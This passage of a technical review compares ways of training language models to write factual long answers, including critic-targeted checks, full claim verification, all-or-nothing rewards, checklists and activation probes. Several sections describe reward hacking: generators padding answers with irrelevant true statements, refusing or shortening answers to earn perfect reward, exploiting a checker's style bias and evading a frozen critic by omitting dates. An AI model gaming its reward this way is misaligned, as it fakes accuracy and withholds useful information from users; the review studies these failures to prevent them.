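The reward model was ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built on Llama-3 8B and described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. ArmoRM takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness, truthfulness and honesty, as well as less relevant qualities such as code style. Human annotators supplied some of the ratings in the training data, and GPT-4 supplied others.

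A small second network reads the prompt and decides how much weight each rating should get. Wang and colleagues found that most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so they subtract some of the verbosity rating from each one before adding them up:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big).$$

The weights $g_i$ are never negative and sum to one. The constants $\lambda_i$ are chosen to make the adjusted ratings uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. A reward model more than 40 times ArmoRM's size scored 89.3.

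ArmoRM was a good general reward model for its time, and truthfulness was one of the qualities it learned to rate. But like other reward models, it rates truthfulness using what it learned in training, without checking sources.

### Results

RLAC had the highest FActScore in all four combinations of model and length. The table's counts of true and false claims are averages per biography.

| Generator and training | FActScore, 4 sentences | Calls, 4 sentences | True claims, 8 sentences | False claims, 8 sentences | FActScore, 8 sentences | Calls, 8 sentences |
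|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.610 | – | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, ArmoRM | 0.626 | – | 21.02 | 10.02 | 0.677 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, FactTune-FS | 0.754 | 214,911 | 20.65 | 5.99 | 0.775 | 341,657 |
| Qwen3-4B, RLAC | 0.776 | 57,600 | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 | 48,000 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.696 | – | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, ArmoRM | 0.654 | – | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
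| Qwen3-8B, FactTune-FS | 0.786 | 168,735 | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLAC | 0.796 | 38,400 | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, RLAC cut the average number of false claims from 12 to three and raised FActScore from 0.653 to 0.889. FactTune-FS reached 0.867 with 5.7 times as many verification calls, and ArmoRM reached 0.723 with none. (Each score in the table equals the average number of true claims divided by the average number of claims. This gives long biographies more weight than the original FActScore, which averages the scores of individual texts.)

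RLAC makes far fewer calls, but its lead over FactTune-FS is small, between 0.010 and 0.042 across four comparisons. Wu and colleagues repeated one of these, Qwen3-4B at eight sentences, with three random seeds. RLAC averaged 0.831 (standard deviation 0.016) and FactTune-FS averaged 0.793 (standard deviation 0.017). With only three runs each, a 95% confidence interval for the difference extends from about zero to 0.075. This interval accounts for variation between training runs, but not for variation in which people are in the test.

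The main result for Qwen3-8B comes from single runs. If that model's runs vary as much as the smaller one's, two equally good methods would often differ by about 0.02, the size of the reported gap. Still, RLAC scored higher than FactTune-FS in every setting, so it is probably at least as good by this measure.

Some of RLAC's lead also comes from producing fewer claims. Compared with FactTune-FS, the Qwen3-8B generator trained with RLAC produced 0.81 fewer false claims per eight-sentence biography, but also 0.77 fewer true ones. The three-seed experiment is better evidence of an improvement, because RLAC produced 1.3 fewer false claims than FactTune-FS and nearly as many true ones (21.5 versus 21.7).

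Training with ArmoRM improved FActScore in three of the four settings but lowered it in the fourth, from 0.696 to 0.654. Wu and colleagues see reward hacking in these results because the generator kept moving away from its starting point without a matching gain in accuracy. They also say that ArmoRM inflates the output. This is clearest for Qwen3-4B at four sentences, where training added an average of 4.5 true claims and 2.3 false ones per biography. About two-thirds of the added claims were true, a slightly higher share than in the untrained model's biographies. A reader who wanted more information might well prefer the longer biographies, so in this case it's hard to tell reward hacking from a different standard of quality.

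### Another model and another subject

Wu and colleagues repeated the eight-sentence experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both generator and critic. They show the results only as curves, but RLAC's accuracy again rose during training with fewer calls than FactTune-FS, and ArmoRM again gained much less once the generator had moved far from its starting point. This makes it less likely that the earlier results came from a quirk of the Qwen models.

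They also tried medical topics, using 120 common conditions for training and 50 for testing, with Qwen3-4B writing eight sentences.

| Training | True claims | False claims | FActScore | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 3.38 | 0.909 | – |
| ArmoRM | 35.1 | 2.36 | 0.937 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 34.2 | 1.99 | 0.945 | 524,329 |
| RLAC | 35.2 | 1.67 | 0.955 | 76,800 |

On the medical test, the methods rank in the same order as on biographies, but the differences are much smaller. The untrained model already got most of the facts right, so every method had less to correct. ArmoRM came within 0.018 of RLAC without lookups, whereas it trailed by 0.166 in the main biography comparison. This may be because facts about common illnesses appear in far more training text than facts about individual people, so a reward model can judge more of them without looking them up. The test used one run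 per method, and RLAC's lead over FactTune-FS is about one fewer false claim in every three answers.

### Counting the calls

The reported totals make it possible to reconstruct the cost. In one round, RLAC makes

$$120 \text{ people} \times 10 \text{ biographies} \times 4 \text{ proposals} = 4{,}800 \text{ calls}.$$

All four of RLAC's call totals for biographies are multiples of 4,800, corresponding to 8, 10, 12 and 16 rounds. Checking every claim in 1,200 biographies with 30 claims each would take 36,000 calls a round. At that rate, FactTune-FS's 438,949 calls would cover about 12 rounds.

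| Qwen3-8B, eight sentences | RLAC | FactTune-FS |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per biography | 4 | about 30 |
| Calls per round | 4,800 | about 36,000 |
| Rounds | 16 | about 12 |
| Total calls | 76,800 | 438,949 |

RLAC therefore makes about 7.5 times fewer calls per round, but training for more rounds offsets some of that saving. Wu and colleagues report that RLAC reached a FActScore of 0.84 after about 67,000 calls, against 368,000 for FactTune-FS. By the same arithmetic, RLAC also took more rounds to reach that score, 14 against roughly ten, so its generator had to write more biographies and go through more updates.

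RLAC saves more calls on longer texts. With Qwen3-8B, FactTune-FS used 4.4 times as many calls as RLAC at four sentences and 5.7 times as many at eight. With Qwen3-4B, the ratio rose from 3.7 to 7.1. Most of this increase is by design, since RLAC makes four proposals whether a biography contains 17 claims or 30. The ratio would be much larger for a 20-page report with a thousand claims if four proposals were still enough, but these experiments didn't test texts longer than eight sentences.

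The call count leaves out the computation used by the critic, which has to write 76,800 proposals over 16 rounds, each with a reason. Training the critic also requires updating a second model as large as the generator and keeping a frozen copy of it. Each proposal goes through both the lookup and the entailment test, and the exact multiples of 4,800 suggest that Wu and colleagues count the two together as one call. For FactTune-FS, the count leaves out the computation a language model uses to split every biography into claims before checking begins.

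Whether RLAC saves resources overall depends on what each lookup requires. If each one requires a paid search or a human expert, the saving in lookups will easily outweigh the resources the critic uses. If a lookup means a small model reading a few stored passages, the critic could use up much of the saving. Wu and colleagues show that RLAC needs fewer lookups, but they don't report running times or total computation, so their results don't establish an overall saving.

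### What the validator and the critic contribute

Wu and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. In one run they replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, and in another they froze the critic so that only the generator learned. Both runs used Qwen3-4B and eight-sentence biographies.

| Training | True claims | False claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
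| RLAC with random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
| RLAC with a frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| RLAC | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

The drop of 0.012 with random verdicts is small enough to be chance, but the run rules out the possibility that RLAC succeeds only because repeated DPO on a model's own writing improves accuracy whatever the reward. The gain has to come from the verdicts. The run provides little evidence about realistic validators, which are wrong some of the time but not half the time.

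The frozen critic result counts more against RLAC, because the frozen critic produced a slightly higher FActScore than the trained one. Wu and colleagues object that the generator scored higher by stating fewer facts, and on their project page they call this "over-precision rather than genuine improvement". True claims fell from 19.6 to 17.8 with the frozen critic, whereas full RLAC raised them to 21.6.

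Compared with the frozen-critic run, full RLAC adds 3.8 true claims and 1.1 false ones to each biography. The frozen critic therefore gives the better biography if one false claim does more harm than about 3.6 true claims do good. That might be the case for a medical leaflet, but probably not for a casual summary. Nearly all of the improvement in FActScore happened without training the critic. Training it seems to add information, though each version was run only once.

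The pass rates may explain why the two runs differ. With the frozen critic, the share of proposals that the validator judged true soon rose to about 81%, so only about 19% exposed an error. With the trained critic, the share rose more slowly and reached only about 60%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the generator learned to evade the frozen critic's fixed habits. For example, if a critic always questions dates, a generator can evade it by leaving dates out.

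In both runs, about 18% of the claims in the final biographies were false, so checking a claim at random would find an error about 18% of the time. The frozen critic's hit rate late in training was almost exactly that. The trained critic's was 40%, about twice as high. This comparison is rough, because the hit rates come from biographies of people in the training set and the error rates from biographies of people in the test set. But it suggests that the trained critic was choosing well and that the frozen critic had stopped doing so.

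Training the critic can lower factuality at first. In the main Qwen3-8B run, FActScore initially fell from 0.653 to 0.641. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a critic that was still early in training and often made trivial or wrong proposals. The drop is no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, but their explanation is plausible, since the generator learns very little from a biography that passes because the critic asked about the wrong claim.

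### Training and testing with the same checker

RLAC's validator reuses the part of FActScore that judges single claims, and the final test also uses FActScore. FactTune-FS has the same overlap. If the checker wrongly rejects some kinds of true claims, such as those Wikipedia omits, both methods can raise their scores by avoiding those claims, without making the biographies more accurate.

Some evidence suggests that the overlap does not explain most of the gain. Tian and colleagues hired people to check biographies written by Llama-1 7B before and after FactTune-FS training. FActScore rose from 0.669 to 0.921, and human-measured accuracy rose from 0.582 to 0.846. FActScore overstated accuracy by eight or nine points at both stages, but the improvement was similar on both measures.

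This is reassuring about large gains from a single round of training, but less so about the 0.022 gap between RLAC and FactTune-FS, which is much smaller than the checker's error. RLAC also trains for many more rounds and adds a critic that is rewarded for finding claims the checker will reject, even if they are true. A human check would help, but Wu and colleagues report none. A second automatic checker would also help. *Mask-DPO* (2025), another DPO method for factual text, used a checker called ANAH-v2 to build its training data and then evaluated with FActScore as well, to guard against reward hacking.

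Measured gains in factuality can depend heavily on the test used. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used five other factuality methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave the resulting models the same tests, scoring long answers with VeriScore and web search. Apart from two results on long answers, no method significantly outperformed the original model. One of the five, FLAME, uses DPO on answers ranked by the share of supported claims, as FactTune-FS does. Amatya and colleagues did reproduce FLAME's factuality gain when they used its original setup.

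They did not test RLAC or FactTune-FS, and they trained small add-on modules instead of the whole model, in one case with a tenth of the original training budget. Their results therefore do not refute those of Wu and colleagues. But they found that switching the evidence source or the language model used as judge changed the scores more than any training method did, which is a good reason to be cautious about a two-point lead on one measure.

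The test set of only 50 people adds to the uncertainty. Models are much less accurate about obscure people than about famous ones, so a handful of obscure people could shift the average noticeably. All the methods were tested on the same people, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the absolute scores. But the ranking could still change with a different 50, especially where methods differ by only 0.010.

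The comparison with ArmoRM has a different problem. RLAC and FactTune-FS were trained with verdicts from the same checker used in the test, while ArmoRM scored answers for general quality, so its loss is unsurprising. A fairer test would train a reward model on FActScore verdicts, perhaps from the first round's 1,200 biographies, and then use it without further lookups. The lookup-free variant of FactTune, which scores claims by how consistently a model answers questions about them, suggests that such a reward model could do much better than ArmoRM. The experiments show that ArmoRM is a poor substitute for checking facts, but they don't show that every learned score would be.

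### The missing test: random claims

RLAC checks fewer claims than FactTune-FS and also chooses which ones to check. Training a generator with checks on four randomly chosen claims per biography, at the same 4,800 calls a round, would separate the effects of these two differences. Wu and colleagues did not run this experiment.

Random checks would give noisy training pairs, but most would favor the more accurate text. If two biographies each make 30 claims, with three false in one and six in the other, four random checks of each give different results about 60% of the time. The better biography comes out ahead in about three-quarters of those cases. Random checking also needs no second model, although something still has to split the text into claims first.

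The experiments also lack a control that checks every claim in fewer biographies. Checking two biographies per person this way would take about 7,200 calls a round, compared with RLAC's 4,800, and would give one reliable pair per person instead of many less reliable ones. Without either control, the experiments show that RLAC beats one form of exhaustive checking that takes many calls, but not that it makes the best use of 4,800 calls.

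*SimulRAG* (Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2025) compared checking chosen claims with checking random ones, but for correcting finished answers, not for training. The system splits answers to scientific questions into claims and checks some of them against a simulator, such as a climate model. One method of choosing claims uses uncertainty. The system writes several answers to the same question and selects the claims that have the least support among them. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for GPT-4o on climate questions.

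| How the system chose claims | 15% checked | 25% checked | 45% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.669 | 0.679 | 0.704 |
| By the model's stated confidence | 0.652 | 0.647 | 0.739 |
| By disagreement between answers | 0.689 | 0.711 | 0.744 |

Checking 25% of the claims, chosen by disagreement, gave a slightly better result than checking 45% at random. Choosing claims well can therefore save nearly half the checks, which is much smaller than the sevenfold saving per round in RLAC. If the same held in training, most of RLAC's saving would come from checking fewer claims, and only part from choosing which ones to check.

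Stated confidence did worse than random choice at the two smaller budgets. RLAC's critic also starts out as a language model giving its opinion about which claim is wrong, and its first opinion in the Wadud example was poor. The critic may therefore need training before it can beat random choice. RLAC makes four checks on a 30-claim biography, which is at the low end of this range of budgets, where Xu and colleagues found that a model's opinion helped least.

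## Training on factual text with whole-answer rewards, checklists and probes

RLAC and FactTune-FS differ in the form of their reward as well as in the number of claims they check. RLAC gives each biography a pass or a fail, whereas FactTune-FS ranks biographies by a graded score. Other researchers have compared these two forms of reward directly, and some have replaced lookups during training with a checklist written beforehand or a small learned scorer. Their experiments help separate the effect of choosing claims well from the effect of the reward's form.

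### Checking every claim during training

FactTune-FS scores a batch of finished biographies and then trains on the results. Online reinforcement learning needs a reward for every new answer before it can next update the generator, so a slow checker delays the whole run. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues made VeriScore fast enough for this. Unlike FActScore, VeriScore extracts only the claims that evidence could verify, and it searches Google instead of Wikipedia. Running it during training took 32 high-end GPUs, as many as the training updates used.

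If an answer contains $T$ claims and the search results support $F$ of them, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer to a reference answer}].$$

The first term is factual precision. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues add 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This also weakens the simplest hack, which is to make only one correct claim, because such an answer scores 0.50 while an answer with 30 correct claims scores 0.97. The second term rewards detail. The third checks relevance by having the original model compare the new answer with one from a reference model. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

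The generator was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first fine-tuned on its own most accurate answers and then trained with GRPO. The table gives averages over six question sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred an answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
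| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone made the answers here less useful, though not less detailed. Adding the detail term produced the highest precision of the six models but the lowest win rate, because the generator padded its answers with correct general statements that had little to do with the question. FActScore doesn't measure relevance either, so it would not reveal such padding in biographies from models trained with RLAC or FactTune-FS.

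The relevance term fixed most of the problem but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The detail term was optional. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues set its weight, $\lambda$, to zero in their main model, but consider $\lambda = 0.01$ reasonable for users who want longer answers.

Their DPO version, trained on pairs of similar length, reached a precision of 67.8% with 25.7 supported claims and a win rate of 37.8%. The fairest comparison is with the GRPO run that rewarded only precision, which did somewhat better on all three measures. Live rewards therefore helped, but adding the relevance term raised the win rate more than switching from DPO did.

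### All-or-nothing rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried a simpler reward. An answer gets 1 if a checker finds no error anywhere in it, and 0 otherwise. They call this Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR, and it works as follows:

1. Before training, a program searches Google for pages relevant to each prompt and saves up to ten of them.
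2. When the generator writes an answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
3. A larger language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the answer and the passages together and looks for contradictions.

Binary RAR's checker doesn't split the answer into claims, so it processes answers two to four times as fast as VeriScore. It is also more lenient, because it accepts unsupported claims unless the passages contradict them, while VeriScore counts them against the answer.

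Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B using GRPO with three rewards: Binary RAR, the share of claims that VeriScore supports, and a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. For long answers, they measured the share of claims that were false. For short answers, they measured the share of questions the model answered wrongly when it was allowed to say "I don't know". They also used ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges open-ended answers.

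| Generator and reward | False claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
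| Qwen3-4B, quality rating | 68.1% | 67.2% | 42.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

The quality rating made long answers slightly less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised an answer's rating by only 0.1, because the judge gave more weight to detail.

Binary RAR had the best factual results for both models. In biographies by Qwen3-8B, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so nearly all the dropped claims were false.

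Much of the improvement on short questions came from declining to answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, the trained Qwen3-8B output "I don't know" 55.2% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while correct ones fell from about 20% to 18%. When Chen, Asai and colleagues told the model to guess, it was as accurate as before training, so training had not erased its knowledge.

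A generator could get a perfect reward by never answering. A strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model prevents this, but with a weak penalty, the generator learned to write short, uninformative answers. This hack also works on precision scores. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training when the score on any general test fell by more than 10%, so those tests are not fully independent evidence that the model kept its skills.

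The comparison with VeriScore is not entirely fair, because the VeriScore reward in these runs had no relevance term. In the earlier study, that term prevented the kind of drop seen here on AlpacaEval, from 54.7 to 42.2.

Chen, Asai and colleagues ran a better test of the all-or-nothing reward by keeping the same checker, Qwen3-32B, and the same evidence, but having it rate factuality from 0 to 10 instead of giving a 1 or 0. The generator learned to exploit the checker's bias toward certain styles, and the balance between accuracy and general quality was worse than with the 1-or-0 reward. They also turned VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward by setting the pass mark at 0.5, which again lowered general quality. But this is weak evidence about all-or-nothing rewards, because an answer could pass with half its claims unsupported.

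### Could the form of the reward explain RLAC's lead?

RLAC's precision on biographies was 1.0 to 4.2 percentage points higher than FactTune-FS's. Binary RAR beat the graded VeriScore reward by 3.1 points on long answers with Qwen3-8B and by 9.2 points with Qwen3-4B. If a pass-or-fail verdict brought similar gains in RLAC, it could account for RLAC's whole lead in precision, even if the critic chose claims no better than chance. RLAC's lead was also larger with the 4B model, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

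A later comparison found almost no difference between the two rewards. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained five models with each reward as baselines for their own method. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by the number expected for that kind of question, capped at 100%.

| Generator | Precision / recall, untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
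|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 / 75.0 | 55.5 / 73.4 | 54.9 / 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 / 79.4 | 60.3 / 78.0 | 62.7 / 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 / 79.9 | 64.9 / 81.1 | 63.8 / 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 / 63.2 | 54.4 / 73.5 | 54.6 / 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 / 67.7 | 63.0 / 80.6 | 62.6 / 81.0 |

Averaged over the five models, the two rewards differ by less than 0.1 points in precision and by less than 0.2 in recall. Binary RAR has a clear lead in precision only with Qwen3-8B, and almost all of that lead comes from one of the five test sets, where it also lost 11 points of recall.

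More notably, neither reward improved precision much in the experiments by Luo and colleagues. With Binary RAR, the precision of Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported a rise from 23.8% to 54.2%. The two groups used different training prompts and different versions of the VeriScore reward, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own. If training had little effect in the runs by Luo and colleagues, the near-tie between the rewards is weak evidence about how they compare when training works.

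So the pass-or-fail reward may account for none, some or all of RLAC's lead in accuracy, but it cannot explain why RLAC uses fewer lookups.

The obvious test would be to rerun RLAC's biography experiment, checking every claim and passing only texts with no errors. This would probably fail at the start, because almost none of the untrained model's biographies would pass, leaving DPO with almost no pairs of passing and failing texts. Similarly, Chen, Asai and colleagues decided against using DPO with Binary RAR because the answers to many prompts all passed or all failed.

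Binary RAR works with GRPO partly because it misses some errors. It checks each answer against only eight passages, so it doesn't penalize errors on points they don't mention. After training, 46% of the claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies were still false by the stricter test, so if Binary RAR had caught every error, the model would rarely have been rewarded. Like Binary RAR, RLAC rejects an answer for any error it finds, but its way of looking for errors lets some flawed answers through.

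A whole-answer reward, graded or not, also doesn't show where the error is. RLAC's validator identifies which claim failed, but DPO then makes the entire biography less likely. Luo and colleagues' method keeps this information. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, VeriScore checks each step, and a program labels the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to leave out or soften anything that rests on an unreliable step. The model learns to produce both the labels and the edited answer, so it needs no outside check after training.

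Training Qwen3-8B to imitate GPT-5's edits raised precision from 60.2% to 70.8% and lowered recall from 79.4% to 73.1%. The improvement was much larger than with either reward in the same study. But imitation and reinforcement learning are very different ways to train, so we can't attribute the whole difference to knowing where the errors are.

### A checklist written in advance

Another way to save lookups is to do them before training begins. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, start from the idea that a generator should say as much as possible of what it already knows, and nothing else. For each training question they sample eight answers from the original model, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. From the results they build two things:

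- a checklist of important supported claims, with an average of 11 per question for their 14-billion-parameter model
- a truthfulness model, trained on supported and refuted claims, which estimates whether a claim is true without looking it up.

During training, the generator earns reward for covering the checklist, for not contradicting it, and for making claims that the truthfulness model rates highly. Smaller rewards cover general quality, length and format. The truthfulness model is needed because the checklist can't be used to assess claims that aren't on it. The model classified 83.5% of claims correctly on a test with equal numbers of true and false ones, so it is useful but far from reliable on any single claim.

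The next table compares rewards for training Qwen2.5-14B, starting from either the raw model or a version already fine-tuned on a reasoning model's output. Precision and recall are for long questions based on Wikipedia, with recall counting up to 32 supported claims. The win rate is for a separate set of questions, LongFact, and compares each trained model with its own starting point.

| Starting model and reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
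|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model, untrained | 0.435 | 0.661 | – |
| Raw, live FActScore | 0.473 | 0.532 | 54.7% |
| Raw, checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0% |
| Raw, truthfulness model only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8% |
| Raw, checklist and truthfulness model | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6% |
| Fine-tuned model, no further training | 0.532 | 0.503 | – |
| Fine-tuned, live FActScore | 0.647 | 0.472 | 29.6% |
| Fine-tuned, live FActScore and number of claims | 0.568 | 0.616 | 70.3% |
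| Fine-tuned, checklist and truthfulness model | 0.597 | 0.663 | 79.3% |

The truthfulness model alone raised precision to 0.724, but the generator included much less in its answers. The checklist alone kept recall high but did not improve precision. Using both improved precision without lowering recall.

When training started from the fine-tuned model, a live FActScore reward gave higher precision than the full method but much lower recall. Adding a reward for the number of claims closed most of the recall gap. Much of the method's advantage over plain FActScore therefore comes from rewarding coverage, which a developer could also do with live lookups.

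Its stronger selling point is speed. Li and colleagues measured how long each part of a training step took:

| Part of a training step | Checklist and truthfulness model | Live FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | 35 s | 35 s |
| Computing the rewards | 127 s | 1,056 s |
| Everything else | 50 s | 50 s |
| Whole step | 212 s | 1,141 s |

The drop from 1,056 to 127 seconds is an 8.3-fold reduction. The paper gives it as 5.4-fold, which is the correct figure for the whole step. In a separate measurement, FActScore made about 52 searches per answer and VeriScore about 33, while the new reward made none.

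The searches have moved to the preparation stage, which took about 20 hours on four GPUs. Each training step is then 929 seconds shorter on 16 GPUs, so the GPU time saved makes up for the preparation after about 20 of the roughly 400 steps in a full run.

Li and colleagues' method also needs far fewer lookups than running FActScore live during training. They checked about 690,000 claims to prepare the 14B model's training data, whereas live FActScore would need about 11 million searches for a full run, at 52 searches for each of about 212,000 answers. Their method needs fewer because it checks eight answers per question once and reuses the results, not because it picks out suspicious claims. They say the checklists and reward models can serve other model sizes, although they built separate ones for each of the three sizes they tested.

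The drawback is that the reward reflects the original model's knowledge. If the generator starts making false claims that the original model never made, the checklist won't cover them, and the truthfulness model's judgment of them will be a guess.

### Probes that read the model's activations

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, use an even smaller learned scorer. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Earlier work had suggested that these often contain information about whether a claim is true, even when the model fails to express it in words. Prasad and colleagues trained four probes on Gemma-3-12B, using labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. The probes take part in training as follows:

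1. One probe marks the parts of an answer that make factual claims.
2. A second estimates the probability that each claim is false.
3. If the probability is high enough, the generator looks at the claim again in a separate context and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
4. A third probe scores retractions, or a fourth scores corrections. Multiplying the score by ratings for clarity and relevance gives the reward.

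The first two probes replace RLAC's critic, and the last two replace its validator. The method is therefore a form of targeted verification that uses a learned score instead of an outside check. The reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so the generator cannot raise its reward by changing its own activations.

The trained model produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original, but most of this reduction depends on corrections made while the model is answering. Without corrections, it produced 10% fewer hallucinations. Another 35 percentage points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which apparently made it less likely to hallucinate in the text that followed. The remaining 13 points came from the corrections themselves. The model also wrote 32 versions of each correction and used a probe to choose among them.

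When the model did not insert corrections into the text as it wrote, the total reduction was 31%. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction when it had the probes and inserted its corrections. The 58% reduction is therefore a result for the whole system, and the 10% figure is the one to compare with other training methods.

The probes found only 56% of the hallucinations. The trained model corrected 22% of those it was shown by the probes, retracted 36%, and failed to correct or retract the other 42% properly. Gemini supplied the training labels and graded the results, so its consistent mistakes could inflate the improvement, although Prasad and colleagues audited the grades by hand.

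Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, excluding the cost of labelling the probes' training data. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much.

### Does a specialised score beat a general one?

A score trained on factual claims seems to work better than a general quality score. The general quality rating made long answers less accurate in the experiments by Chen, Asai and colleagues, and ArmoRM gave small or uneven gains on biographies. Used alone, the truthfulness model raised the raw Qwen2.5-14B's FActScore from 46.8% to 69.6%, while a live FActScore reward raised it to 54.8%. Training with the truthfulness model also made Qwen's answers much less detailed, so some of the gain came from leaving out difficult facts.

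The probes allow a cleaner comparison because the score they were tested against came from the same model. Prasad and colleagues generated 256 possible corrections for each suspected error and kept the one that scored highest. Choosing with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Gemma's activations evidently held information missing from its ratings, which fits the poor results Xu and colleagues got from a model's stated confidence.

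But a language model asked for a rating differs from a trained reward model like ArmoRM. None of these papers trained a general reward model and a factual one on equal terms and then compared the generators trained with each. The evidence favours specialised scores, but it doesn't show how large the advantage is.

### Which figures can be compared

The table sets out the main result for each kind of reward.

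| Reward and generator | Precision | Number of claims | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore with relevance, Llama-3.1-8B, six question sets | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 supported | Win rate 54.4% |
| Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B, biographies | 23.8% → 54.2% | 8.8 → 8.6 supported | Ten tests: 61.6 → 62.2 |
| Checklist and truthfulness model, Qwen2.5-14B, LongFact | 68.5% → 70.4% | about 39 → 50 supported | Win rate 94.6% |
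| Probes without corrections, Gemma-3-12B | 10% fewer hallucinations | 63.6 → 63.4 in total | MMLU (general knowledge): 69.2 → 67.2; nine other tests within 1 point |

The scores in the precision column are not directly comparable across papers. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 65.3% on biographies in the RLAC experiments, 30.7% in those by Luo and colleagues and 23.8% in those by Chen, Asai and colleagues. The experiments used the same model but different biography subjects, prompts, evidence and checkers, and these differences affected the scores more than any of the training methods did. Gains are somewhat safer to compare than absolute scores, but a model that starts at 24% has far more obvious errors to remove than one that starts at 69%.

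Papers also report gains in different units. The 23.1 in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* is a difference in percentage points. The 39.3% reported by Chen, Asai and colleagues is a reduction relative to the original error rate. The 58% for probes is also a relative reduction, but it includes corrections made at answer time.

The win rates are based on different judges and opponents. The 94.6% is high partly because the opponent was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Answers grew from around 100 tokens to around 700 during training.

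Only two of these studies tested skills such as mathematics, and both found little change. The clearest damage from a factual reward was to open-ended answers. Training Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward, without a relevance term, lowered its AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. Neither precision nor the number of supported claims would show such a loss.

The methods' efficiency is the hardest thing to compare. Running VeriScore in parallel took under five seconds per answer on the 32 GPUs that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used, and 10.9 seconds on the two that Li and colleagues used for their timing test. Efficiency is reported as a number of verification calls for RLAC, a relative speed for Binary RAR, and a dollar cost for the probes. Converting between these measures would require knowing the price of a search and the size of the model that reads the results.

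## Training on code: one chosen test, a full test suite, or a learned score

The biography experiments left two doubts about RLAC's lead. Its pass-or-fail reward might have helped whether or not the critic chose well, and ArmoRM was a weak baseline because it was trained to rate general quality. The code experiment by Wu and colleagues is a fairer comparison on both points. Its two baselines come from *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). One rewards a program only if it passes every test in a suite, so its reward is also pass-or-fail. The other is a reward model trained on test results.

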